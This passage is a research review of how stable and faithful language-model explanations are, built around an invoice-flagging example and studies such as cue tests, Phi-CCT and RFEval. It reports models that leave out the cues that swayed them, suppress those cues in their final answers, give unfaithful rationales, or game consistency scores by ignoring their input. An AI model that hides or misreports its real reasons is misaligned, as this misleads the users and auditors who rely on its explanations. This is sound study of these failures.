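| "This invoice charges more than the agreement allows." | 0.24 | 0 | 0.88 |
| "The amount is below the contract cap." | 0.89 | 1 | 1 |

The first gives the same reason in other words but scores as unstable, while the second contradicts the original and scores as very stable. BLEU has the same weakness, since a paraphrase can share no sequences of words with the original. A model that repeated boilerplate such as "This invoice does not meet company policy" every time would score a perfect 1 on every measure without telling anyone what was wrong. A person or a second model could instead judge whether two texts give the same reason, but then the result would depend on the judge.

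*RobustExplain* scores how stable explanations of shopping recommendations stay when the purchase history changes. The researchers generated artificial purchase histories and altered them in five ways, such as adding random items, shuffling the order or removing data. Four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters explained a recommendation of the same product before and after each change, giving 500 pairs of explanations per model. Overall scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.53, and the largest model scored highest. Among the components of the score, length was the most stable, averaging 0.71, and structure was the least stable, at 0.38.

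A score near 0.50 is hard to interpret without baselines, such as the score for two explanations of the same undisturbed history or for explanations written for two different shoppers. Some of the changes also looked sensible. After the researchers shuffled the dates in one history, the model stopped mentioning the shopper's "recent trend" towards summer clothing and referred to overall fashion preferences, as a faithful explanation might well do. Zhang and colleagues caution against treating 0.50 as a failure, because explanations should respond when preferences really change.

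The average score fell from 0.533 at the mildest level of disturbance to 0.517 at the fourth, then rose to 0.524 at the most severe. The researchers attribute the rise to models falling back on generic explanations once the history became too noisy, but differences this small deserve little weight. The paper is also inconsistent about which type of disturbance was hardest.

### Rankings of important words

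Other studies score explanations that rank parts of the input by importance. This avoids the problem of rewording, because a reader can check directly whether "amount" is at the top of the list. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) measures stability as the cosine similarity between word-importance values for inputs with the same label. This assumes that inputs with the same label should have similar explanations, but two invoices can deserve the same flag for different reasons.

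Zhang, Zhao and colleagues at Workday, a business-software company, wrote both *RobustExplain* and *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. The second paper studies word rankings for classifiers of the kind that businesses use. The researchers removed one word at a time, measured how far the model's confidence in its label fell, and counted the word that caused the largest fall as the top reason. These rankings come from outside tests of the model, not from rationales it wrote. The researchers then introduced typos, deleted or shuffled words, substituted synonyms, or translated the text into German and back, and checked whether the top word changed. They ran 64,800 such comparisons on film reviews and news articles.

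The top word changed in 47% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa, two older and smaller models that classify text without generating any. For four generative models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, it changed in 12.5% of cases on average, and in 8.3% for the largest. Restricting the comparison to cases where the label stayed the same made little difference. RoBERTa kept its label in every case, yet its top word changed in 46.5% of them, which is clear evidence that a model's explanations can change even when its decisions don't.

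These averages combine types of change that had very different effects. For the older models, the top word changed in 83% of cases after word deletion but only about 3% after synonym substitution or back-translation. Deleting words can remove the top word itself, in which case the explanation has to change. When the changes preserved meaning, both groups of models were stable, with the top word changing in 2% to 3% of cases.

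The tie-breaking rule may also favour confident models. If removing any single word leaves the model's confidence unchanged, all the words tie, and a rule that picks the leftmost word will tend to give a stable result that explains nothing. Checking only cases with unchanged labels does not rule this out. The generative models were at least 50 times larger than the others, so the study can't separate the effect of size from that of design, as its authors acknowledge. They add that a model can be stable but consistently misleading.

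### Asking for the same explanation in different ways

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) tested models' own rankings of what influenced their decisions. Entity resolution is the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as whether two listings are for the same camera. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B did this on ten datasets and scored how much each field, such as title or price, had contributed. They did so under three prompts: a plain one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples.

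The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If one invoice explanation ranks amount, date, country and another ranks date, amount, country, they agree on two pairs out of three, so tau is 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. Identical rankings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0. Tau doesn't account for the size of the gaps, so swapping two reasons of almost equal weight lowers it as much as swapping two of very unequal weight.

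Tau between rankings from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5. A value of 0.6 means that the two rankings order 80% of pairs the same way. The prompts differed in more than wording. Worked examples give a model new information about how to decide, so some change in its reasons could be legitimate. It is harder to justify the mismatch that appeared when the researchers asked for scores for individual words and averaged these within each field. The resulting ranking often had almost no correlation with the model's own ranking of the fields.

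They also asked each model how it had arrived at its scores, collecting 20 answers per model. Claude described the same rule of thumb every time, although its rankings agreed less across prompts than ChatGPT-5's did, so a model can evidently describe its method consistently while the method's results vary. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run a formal algorithm called LIME, which requires many repeated tests of a model, but sometimes admitted that its numbers were "illustrative placeholders". Llama gave many different accounts.

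### The same accuracy with different reasons

In all these tests the model stays fixed while the input or prompt changes. Bogaert and Standaert, of UCLouvain in Belgium, did the reverse in *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations*. They trained a French language model 200 times to tell news reports from opinion pieces, changing only the random seed, which determines such things as the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. They kept the 100 most accurate versions, whose accuracies did not differ significantly, and used a standard technique to work out how much each word contributed to a decision.

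*Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, by Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, found that versions of a text classifier with practically the same accuracy gave weight to different words. The paper compared the seven most important words in each explanation, using only texts that all 100 versions classified the same way. For one 51-word text, most of the words appeared in at least one version's top seven. When training adjusted only the final part of the network, just ten did.

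Freezing therefore made the explanations more stable, while storing the network's numbers at lower precision did not. But Bogaert and Standaert argue that freezing mostly hides the problem, because all the frozen versions share one pre-trained network. That network came from a random training run, and a different run might have led to different explanations.

The choice of score also affects which disagreements between versions are detected. The signal-to-noise ratio divides the variation between words in the average explanation by the variation between versions for each word. If one version gives two words the weights (3, 4) and another gives them (1, 2), both versions rank the second word higher. If the weights are instead (3, 2) and (1, 4), the versions disagree, but each word has the same average and spread as before, so the ratio is unchanged. Correlation with the average explanation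 detects this disagreement, but it misses cases where one version gives every word a higher weight by the same amount. Bogaert and colleagues recommend using correlation for broad comparisons and plots of individual words for a closer look.

Differences between seeds don't show that any of the explanations is unfaithful, because the 100 versions are separate models and each may actually depend on different words. Bogaert and colleagues also leave open whether people would find steadier explanations more plausible, since human explanations vary as well. In practice, though, someone who asks why a text counts as opinion may get an answer that depends on which of the 100 equally good models the developer happened to keep. Retraining the invoice model could similarly change its reasons without changing its accuracy.

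### What a high stability score supports

Suppose the invoice model changes its decision on 2% of several thousand invoices when a tester rewords their covering notes. An analyst can conclude that the wording of the note will rarely decide whether the model flags an invoice, at least for similar invoices and rewordings. The test does not show whether reordering the line items would change the model's decisions, or whether those decisions are correct, since a consistently wrong model could get the same result.

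The analyst should also check that the model responds to changes that matter. If the analyst raises amounts from below the contract cap to above it and the model still changes only 2% of its decisions, the low flip rate reflects insensitivity. Likewise, a rationale that stays the same both when the note changes and when the amount crosses the cap is probably boilerplate. This check is especially important when developers train a model for consistency, because the model can easily raise its score by ignoring the input.

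A low explanation score is a reason to investigate. The model may have reached the same verdict in two ways, had several reasons and mentioned a different one each time, or given at least one unfaithful rationale.

A high score on a rewording test can't rule out unfaithful explanations. Rewording the note doesn't change the supplier's country, so a model that always counts the country against the supplier but cites the amount as its reason would pass. Detecting this requires a counterfactual test that changes the country.

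## Tests of whether explanations are faithful

Testing whether a rationale is faithful requires comparing it with what caused the decision, and researchers usually have no independent record of the cause. They therefore create situations in which they know part of it. They plant an influence in the input, have an observer predict the model's decisions from its explanation, alter the written reasoning, or delete the words that the rationale cites. Reported failure rates range from almost zero to about half of all cases, largely because these methods count different things as failures.

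### Planting a cue

In a cue test, a researcher asks the model a question, then asks it again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer. The researcher keeps the cases in which the model switched to that answer and checks whether its reasoning mentions the cue. For the invoice model, the cue might be a line reading "our senior accountant would flag this one". If adding the line changes the decision from approve to flag, but the rationale mentions only the amount, it has left out something that changed the decision.

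In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of cue. The five cues that added text, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key obtained without permission, led models to switch to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. By type of cue, it was 79% for the answer keys, 54% for the professors' opinions, and 36% for claims that the model had given the suggested answer in an earlier conversation.

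These figures depend heavily on the judge. Young also used a pipeline that searched for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other judge models. Under the pipeline, the rate was 82.6% overall and 97% for professors' opinions. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the opinion. The two methods could easily disagree if a model writes "the professor favours B, but let me check" and then argues for B. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's 2025 hint study, and Young suggests that more explicit cues and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain part of the gap.

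How often models mention the cue also depends on whether researchers check the reasoning text or the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but the omission alone doesn't establish that, because final answers can simply be brief. In either case, a user who sees only an answer that omits the cue doesn't learn about it.

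Cue tests can mislead in other ways. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, point out that a model may not recognise the feature that biased it, so it can't be expected to report it. Its explanation would still omit a cause, but the omission would not be evidence of concealment. An added cue can also work indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the input, which the model then cites. Mayne and colleagues note that stronger models follow planted cues less often, which leaves fewer cases to score.

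### Counting false mentions as well

Young's rate covers only the cases in which the cue influenced the decision, so a model could score 100% by mentioning every cue in its input. An earlier test by Pepa Atanasova and colleagues had the same weakness. They inserted single words into inputs and counted an explanation as unfaithful if a word changed the decision but did not appear in the explanation. A model can pass every time by copying the whole input into its explanation.

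To close this loophole, Siegel and colleagues proposed in 2024 to measure the correlation between an inserted word's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation. In 2025, they introduced a simpler version called Phi-CCT, short for "phi-correlational counterfactual test". For each inserted word, the tester records whether it changed the decision (1 or 0) and whether the new explanation contains it (1 or 0). Phi-CCT is the correlation between these two lists.

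Suppose a tester makes 100 insertions into the invoice model's inputs:

| | Mentioned | Unmentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the decision | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Did not change it | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Calling the four inner cells a, b, c and d, in reading order, the correlation is

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The numerator is 30 × 40 − 20 × 10 = 1,000. The denominator is the square root of 50 × 50 × 40 × 60, or about 2,449, so φ is about 0.41. A model would score 1 if it mentioned all the influential words and no others, and about 0 if its mentions were unrelated to influence.

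*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) instead uses the geometric mean of two detection rates. In the table, the explanations mention 30 of the 50 influential words (60%) and correctly leave out 40 of the 50 others (80%), so the geometric mean is √(0.6 × 0.8), or about 0.69. In the paper's experiments, the rates measure how well a monitor, a second model that reads the reasoning, judges whether a cue changed the answer. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure there because one set of cues changed only 16% of a model's answers, so a monitor that always reported "no influence" would be right 84% of the time.

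If the invoice model mentions every inserted word, it catches all 50 influential words but correctly omits none of the others, so the geometric mean is √(1 × 0) = 0. The numerator of φ is 50 × 0 − 0 × 50 = 0, and the denominator is also zero. φ is therefore undefined, but 0 is the sensible score because mentions that never vary carry no information about influence. Cheah and colleagues base their training reward on all four cells for the same reason.

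A model that mentioned words by tossing a coin would get a φ of about 0 but a geometric mean of about 0.5, so 0.69 is less impressive than it looks. φ also falls when influential words are rare, while the geometric mean does not. In one of Siegel and colleagues' datasets, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer of a large Qwen model. If the detection rates stay at 60% and 80% but only 14 insertions in 1,000 matter, the geometric mean is still 0.69, but φ drops to 0.12 because the model makes about 8 correct mentions and 197 false ones. This is why φ tends to favour short explanations.

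Siegel and colleagues therefore added a third measure, F-AUROC. They asked each model for explanations of several lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", plotted correct mentions against false ones, and took the area under the curve. The area is 0.5 for a model whose mentions are uninformative and 1 for a perfect model, however rare the influential words are.

The tests covered 75 models, with 20,000 word insertions per dataset. In one case, a teacher warned her class about their behaviour in a museum, and the model had to judge whether she was trying to have them enjoy the trip. Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the verdict from neutral to contradiction, and the explanation mentioned the word. In another, describing a building as "grayish" led the model to conclude that a man sweeping the ground was outdoors, but its explanation cited only the sweeping. Within each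 model family, larger models scored better on every measure.

The scoring is crude because it only checks whether the inserted word appears, so a synonym counts as an omission and "the colour is irrelevant" counts as a mention. Every inserted word is an adjective or adverb, so a model trained on the score could learn to repeat adjectives and adverbs. Siegel and colleagues also warn that these are common-sense tasks, on which a competent model's real reasons are probably those people find natural. A model could then score well by writing what a person would write. That strategy would fail for the invoice model, because no accountant would give its real reason.

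### Predicting the next decision

*Simulatability* tests avoid the question of what counts as a mention. An observer sees a model's decision on one case and predicts its decision on a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. If the explanation states the criteria the model really uses, the predictions should improve.

Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest one possible and call the result *normalized simulatability gain*:

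gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers correctly predict 70% of decisions without the explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%, so the explanations removed 30% of the observers' errors. A negative gain means that the explanations misled the observers.

An explanation may not help an observer predict the model's decision in a second case if that case is poorly chosen. If a model judges that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights, an observer still can't predict how it will compare a pea with a dollar bill without knowing what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. Mayne and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing real records, such as those of two heart patients, that differed in at most two features. Five other models served as observers for 7,000 pairs.

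This gain is the reduction in observers' errors mentioned earlier, and it ranged from 11.0% to 36.5% across the 18 models. Observers' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average gain was 43% on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas. For the ten models with reported figures, 6% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction.

A sensible discussion of a patient might help an observer no matter who wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which is good evidence that models have some knowledge of their own criteria. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. The other models' explanations provided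 roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of the gain does not depend on self-knowledge.

Randomness in the models' answers also lowers the scores. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and estimated that an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most common answer to every question would reach a gain of only 78%. The actual gain was 36%, so randomness explains some but not most of the shortfall.

An explanation can score well on simulatability while giving a false reason, if that reason predicts the model's decisions well. If the invoice model counts both the amount and the country against a supplier but mentions only the amount, its explanation will help an observer predict its decisions on every pair of invoices from the same country. The omission shows up only in pairs where the country differs.

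A related test has the model predict its own behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model labelled a text, made the smallest edit that it predicted would change its label, and then labelled the edited text in a fresh step. The study measured faithfulness as the share of edits that did change the label. This is also a flip rate, but here a higher rate means greater faithfulness. The rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

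In the same study, when the researchers told models to identify the key reasons for their label before editing, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with the evidence that human annotators had marked, but fewer of them changed the label. This matters for training models to give good rationales because the instruction made the explanations look better by human standards while making them describe the model's behaviour less well.

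Success on this test is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems, because a model can succeed by understanding film reviews without knowing anything particular about itself. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a review would change the verdict of almost any competent classifier.

### Cutting or corrupting the reasoning

The tests so far concern explanatory faithfulness. To measure causal faithfulness, researchers have to alter the written reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes cutting a chain of thought after each sentence and asking the model for an answer at that point. If the answer is the same after two sentences as after ten, it was probably fixed before the last eight were written. In variants of the test, researchers insert a mistake, reword the beginning, or replace the reasoning with dots.

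This does not settle whether the reasoning is faithful in the explanatory sense, as the paper acknowledges. Parcalabescu and Frank add that a model may reasonably ignore a planted mistake if it can answer from the question alone.

*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they already held a strong belief about the question, but that unfaithful reasoning was more common when their beliefs were weak. If a model's answer stays the same however its reasoning is edited, that may therefore show only that the model was sure from the start, as the invoice model might be about a bill for ten times the agreed price.

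The largest recent test of this kind is *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026). For each of 7,186 problems in seven areas, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed the argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. They kept only cases in which the argument opposed the position the model had taken without it.

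A model passes if it meets three conditions:

- In its ordinary output, the reasoning and answer support the same position, or the text explains any change.
- The same is true of its output after the planted argument.
- The planted argument changes the position of either the reasoning that follows or the answer.

Twelve open models failed in 49.7% of cases. Qwen3-32B passed most often, at 73%, and Magistral-Small least often, at 26%. Pass rates were lowest in coding (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest in law (70%). Most failures came from the second condition. In a typical failure, which Han and colleagues call a "silent correction", the model continues from a planted arithmetic error and reaches the right answer without mentioning the error.

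The 49.7% figure does not mean that half of ordinary explanations are unfaithful. Inconsistency was comparatively rare in the models' unaltered outputs, and a model that drops a planted argument without comment may treat its own arguments differently. The third condition is also questionable. If it is taken literally, a model fails when it points out the planted error and returns to its original position, because no position has changed, though many readers would call that response exemplary.

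Han and colleagues also compared the same models after different kinds of training. Adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% for MiMo-7B and from 61% to 51% for Olmo-3-7B. They suggest that the reinforcement learning scored the format and the final answer without checking whether the reasoning supported that answer. In line with this, when a published reward for reasoning steps was applied to outputs from a group of DeepSeek models, it gave slightly higher average scores to inconsistent outputs (0.67) than to consistent ones (0.63). The cause is uncertain because the comparison covers only two small model families, and reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning barely changed MiMo's score.

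### Erasing the cited words

When a rationale cites particular words in the input, a tester can delete them. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the model's confidence when the cited words are missing. *Sufficiency* is the fall when only the cited words remain. A faithful rationale should have a high score for comprehensiveness and a low one for sufficiency. (Dasgupta and colleagues' "sufficiency" is a different measure.)

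Suppose the invoice model is 90% confident that it should flag an invoice and cites the line giving the amount. Without that line, its confidence drops to 40%, so comprehensiveness is 0.50. With only that line, its confidence is 85%, so sufficiency is 0.05. Both scores are good. If the model relied on the country instead, deleting the amount might lower its confidence only to 88%, for a comprehensiveness of 0.02.

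Both measures assume that the model treats an input with words deleted much as it treats a normal one. An invoice with no amount is unusual, and the model's confidence might fall for that reason alone. Like other tests that remove one thing at a time, deletion also underrates a reason that appears elsewhere in the input, such as an amount that the covering note repeats. The measures can also be circular, because some of the methods that Sun describes choose which words to highlight by deleting them, which gives those highlights an advantage when the test deletes them again.

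Free-form rationales often cite things that aren't words in the input. Atanasova and colleagues dealt with this by turning the explanation into a new input and checking whether the model made the same decision. The rules for constructing the new input depend on the task, and Parcalabescu and Frank note that the share of explanations judged unfaithful reached 14% on one dataset and 40% on another. They suspect the difference comes from the rules.

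### Contradictory answers with coherent defences

Unlike the tests above, which all involve an intervention, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for unfaithfulness in ordinary questions by asking them in both directions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". One pair compared the Ajay River in India with Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river lies south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those 126 runs, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. This argument and the one about hemispheres are each coherent when read alone.

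To exclude random errors, the researchers flagged a pair only if it met three conditions. Accuracy on the two versions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean towards yes or no across all questions of that type. And the version it got wrong had to be the one whose correct answer went against this lean. Of 4,834 pairs, they flagged 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. None of these models is recent.

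The flagged pairs suggest that the model leans towards an answer and then finds reasons for it. The wording may instead affect which facts the model recalls, and the model may reason honestly from those facts. Arcuschin and colleagues favour the first account, partly because they detected some of the bias in the model's internal activity before the reasoning began, but they call their evidence preliminary. Their rates are best treated as minimums, because the test would never flag a model that answers both versions correctly but invents its reasons.

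*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) applied a similar idea to models' reports about their own state. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, and to rate their distress from 1 to 7 at each step. They could also use a tool whose description promised to clear "processing strain", but which had no effect on the task. After they used it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded at the task.

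The wording clearly influenced the reports. Some fall in the ratings would be expected anyway if models used such a tool when their ratings were at a peak, but a tool with a neutral description produced smaller falls in all four models. Pairing the soothing description with a neutral response also had as much effect as the full version. The reports could still be faithful, because the wording might have changed an internal state that the models then reported accurately, as Szeider acknowledges. In either case, the ratings were a poor measure of how the task was going. The study concerns reports of a state, so it is only indirect evidence about the reasons that models give for decisions.

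### Why the results differ

The optimistic and pessimistic findings conflict less than their headlines suggest, because each failure rate is a share of something different.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Share of what | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | The reasoning does not acknowledge the cue | Answers that a cue changed | 30% |
| Han and colleagues | An unexplained change of position, or no effect from the planted argument | Cases where the planted argument opposed the model's view | 50% |
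| Arcuschin and colleagues | Systematically contradictory answers | All pairs of questions | 0.04–13.5% |
| Mayne and colleagues | The explanation misleads all five observers | All pairs of cases | 6–15% |

The rate of unacknowledged influence in Young's result depends heavily on the denominator. The models failed to acknowledge a cue in 3,115 of the 10,276 answers that a cue had changed, or 30%. But they saw a text cue 29,880 times, so an unacknowledged change occurred in about 10% of these runs. The 30% figure is the relevant one for an auditor checking whether models admit to an influence, while estimating how often users will meet an unreported influence of this kind requires something like the 10% figure, adjusted for how common such cues are in practice.

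Scores depend just as much on which failure a test looks for. GPT-OSS-120B scored 85% in Young's test, the second-highest of 12 models, but 27.5% in Han and colleagues' test, the second-lowest of 12. Its explanations usually mention a cue that swayed its answer, but it usually abandons a planted argument without comment. A single faithfulness score would hide this difference.

Mayne and colleagues' positive result is also an average over cases with little incentive for concealment. Explanations can remove a third of an observer's errors and still omit every embarrassing influence on the model's decisions. Mayne and colleagues and Siegel and colleagues both say it is still unknown how faithfulness in harmless settings relates to faithfulness in settings that reward concealment.

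The findings on model size follow a similar pattern. Kalyvas and colleagues and Siegel and colleagues tested models ranging from about a billion parameters or fewer to about 70 billion, and found that larger ones did better. Mayne and colleagues found the same within two open families but no clear trend among the leading commercial models. Young found almost no relationship between size and faithfulness in models with up to 685 billion parameters, and Hase and Potts found that larger models were no more faithful before special training. A plausible explanation is that very small models lack the skill to explain themselves, and that size stops helping much once a model has it.

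### Whether the tests measure inner workings

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that tests like these measure *self-consistency*, whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. Faithfulness concerns the link between an explanation and the process inside the model, but the tests compare only inputs and outputs. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and explanations by separate internal processes that happen to match on the tested inputs.

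To support this, Parcalabescu and Frank ran existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks. The tests gave widely different results, which would be odd if they all measured one property. They also proposed CC-SHAP, a measure that examines the model's processing more closely. It estimates how much each input word contributes to the answer by hiding random selections of words and observing how the model's output changes. It does the same for the explanation and compares the two sets of contributions. If the country contributes most to the invoice model's decision and the amount contributes most to its explanation, the score is low. They apply the same criticism to CC-SHAP, which they describe as a finer test of self-consistency that moves a small step towards faithfulness.

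Arcuschin and colleagues say that they measure "behavioural faithfulness", which is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness to the model's internal computation. Han and colleagues argue for using a behavioural proxy because a complete account of the computation would consist of numbers that nobody could interpret.

Parcalabescu and Frank suggested that using the probabilities a model assigns to its answers, as the 2024 correlational test does, helps to separate tests of faithfulness from tests of self-consistency. Siegel and colleagues respond that Phi-CCT, which uses only the final decisions, accounts for 92% of the variation in the older test's scores. The probabilities evidently add little in practice. The main objection still applies to both tests.

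Mayne and colleagues swapped explanations between models, which is a better reply to the objection that self-explanations are only plausible stories that fit the answer. If that were true, a strong outside model should write equally useful explanations. Self-explanations were slightly more useful, which suggests that they carry some information from inside the model.

The objection also applies more strongly to a passed test than to a failed one. If changing only the supplier's country reverses the invoice model's decision, and the rationale never mentions the country, the rationale has omitted a cause. An auditor can conclude this without examining the model's internals. A rationale that does mention the country might accurately report what influenced the decision, or it might be a learned guess.

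To separate those two possibilities, researchers have to examine how the model produces the explanation. *What Would Falsify It?* sets out a design in which the prompt includes a user's opinion that either matches or contradicts a chosen answer. The researchers fix the model's answer in every condition and then have the model complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because". Since the answer never changes, an intervention can affect only the explanation and the computation behind it, so researchers can test whether the model draws on the opinion again when it explains itself. They would still need a standard for how closely the computation behind the explanation must match the one behind the decision, and Parcalabescu and Frank say it is unclear where to set it.

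## Training experiments on the stability of decisions

Switching on a model's reasoning mode can make its answers to paraphrased questions steadier, but that comparison doesn't show what happens when a developer trains a model to write more coherent rationales. To find out, a researcher could train four copies of one model on the same cases and vary only the rationale and the reward:

| Copy | Writes a rationale before deciding | Reward |
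|---|---|---|
| A | No | Correct decisions |
| B | Yes | Correct decisions |
| C | Yes | Correct decisions and coherent rationales |
| D | Yes | Correct decisions, plus coherence scores shuffled among the rationales |

Comparing A with B measures the effect of writing rationales, and comparing B with C measures the effect of rewarding coherence. Copy D is a control whose reward varies as much as C's but is unrelated to how coherent the rationales were.

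The researcher would then give every copy pairs of new cases that differ only in irrelevant ways, such as an invoice with its line items in two orders, and count how often the decision flips. The researcher should also report accuracy, which limits how many answers can flip, and how each copy responds to changes that should matter. The test needs many pairs. If B flips on 10% of pairs and C on 8%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 pairs and 0.6 with 5,000 (treating the two counts as independent), so only the larger test would clearly separate the effect from chance. Training is partly random, so the researcher should train each copy several times.

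None of the studies covered here fits this design fully. Most have no reward for coherence, measure something other than flips, or both.

### Training on human rationales

*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) reports an early controlled comparison of models trained with and without human-written rationales. The comparison covered six model sizes, from 140 to 774 million parameters. One task used sentence pairs from *e-SNLI*, with 1,000 to 100,000 training examples, and the other used multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, with 1,000 to 7,598. The models gave the label before the rationale, so a rationale could not influence the decision it accompanied, and any effect had to come from training on rationales.

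Ross and colleagues measured robustness to spurious correlations by testing models on examples where relying on those correlations gives the wrong answer. In the sentence-pair data, for instance, the word "nobody" tends to appear with the label "contradiction", and a model can score well by learning that shortcut. This is relevant to stability because a model that relies on "nobody" may change its decision when the word appears for an irrelevant reason. But accuracy on these examples does not measure how often irrelevant changes flip a model's decision, and one of the test sets consists of edits that change the correct label, so the model's decision should change too.

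Rationales made four of the six models more robust on the sentence pairs when data were scarce. They tended to hurt when data were plentiful, and only the larger BART model kept its accuracy on the hard examples. Results on the everyday-knowledge questions were more mixed, and most gains were no bigger than the noise. Within each family of models, the larger one usually gained more or lost less.

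The content of the rationales affected accuracy. With 1,000 sentence pairs, the rationales raised the larger BART model's accuracy on hard examples from 73.8% to 75.9%. When the researchers shuffled the rationales, so that each explained some other example, accuracy fell to 71.3%.

Another of their comparisons bears on coherence. The everyday-knowledge dataset has reasons for the right answer, reasons against the wrong ones, and flowing paragraphs that merge both. With 1,000 examples, the same BART model got 48.3% of questions right without rationales, 50.5% with reasons for the right answer, 44.2% with reasons against the wrong answers, and 46.0% with the merged paragraphs. Shortening the longer texts did not remove the losses. Flowing prose therefore did not help here, but this is a poor test of coherence itself because the merged paragraphs also differ from the others in content.

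Later work has not settled when rationales help. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, review studies with conflicting results. Some found accuracy gains of 0.4% to 3%, while others found mostly none. In their own experiments, people mark the words that justify a label, and training pushes the model's attention (the weights that govern how much it draws on each word) towards those words. The models do not write rationales themselves. The researchers tested four models of 110 to 160 million parameters on 14 versions of six datasets, and average performance improved on six to eight of the 14, depending on the model. The clearest improvement was in BERT's recognition of arguments on unfamiliar topics, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.69 to about 0.79.

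Kamp and colleagues also measured the stability of decisions, but across training runs rather than inputs. They trained each model three times with different random seeds and expected the marked words to make the three runs agree more. Agreement rose on 10 of the 14 dataset versions for BERT but only 8 for Pythia, another of the models. If the marked words made no difference, 7 would be typical. The largest changes were a rise of 0.09 and a fall of 0.06, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

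The main question was whether a developer can tell in advance which rationales will help. Sufficiency, the obvious measure to try, did not predict improvement. It is the fall in a model's confidence when it sees only the marked words. In one film review, the words "the greatest family-oriented" made a model more confident of a positive verdict than the full review did. For BERT, the correlation between sufficiency and improvement across six datasets was −0.49, which is in the expected direction but could easily be chance with so few datasets (p = 0.33).

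Within datasets, the pattern was reversed. On the task where BERT gained most, the trained model correctly classified 95% of the texts in which the unmarked words added most to the original model's confidence, and 33% of those in which they added least. I think some of this gap would appear with any such measure, because a text can score high only if the original model already gave the right label a high probability.

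### Explanations that carry over to related questions

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, trained a model so that its explanation of one answer would fit its answers to others. In their example, a model says that sparrows can fly because all birds can fly, and then says that penguins cannot. The method has three steps:

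1. GPT-4 reads a question and its explanation, and writes related questions that the explanation should answer, such as "Can penguins fly?"
2. Claude 2 answers the new questions, with instructions to stay consistent with the original explanation.
3. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 learns by imitation from the new questions, answers and explanations.

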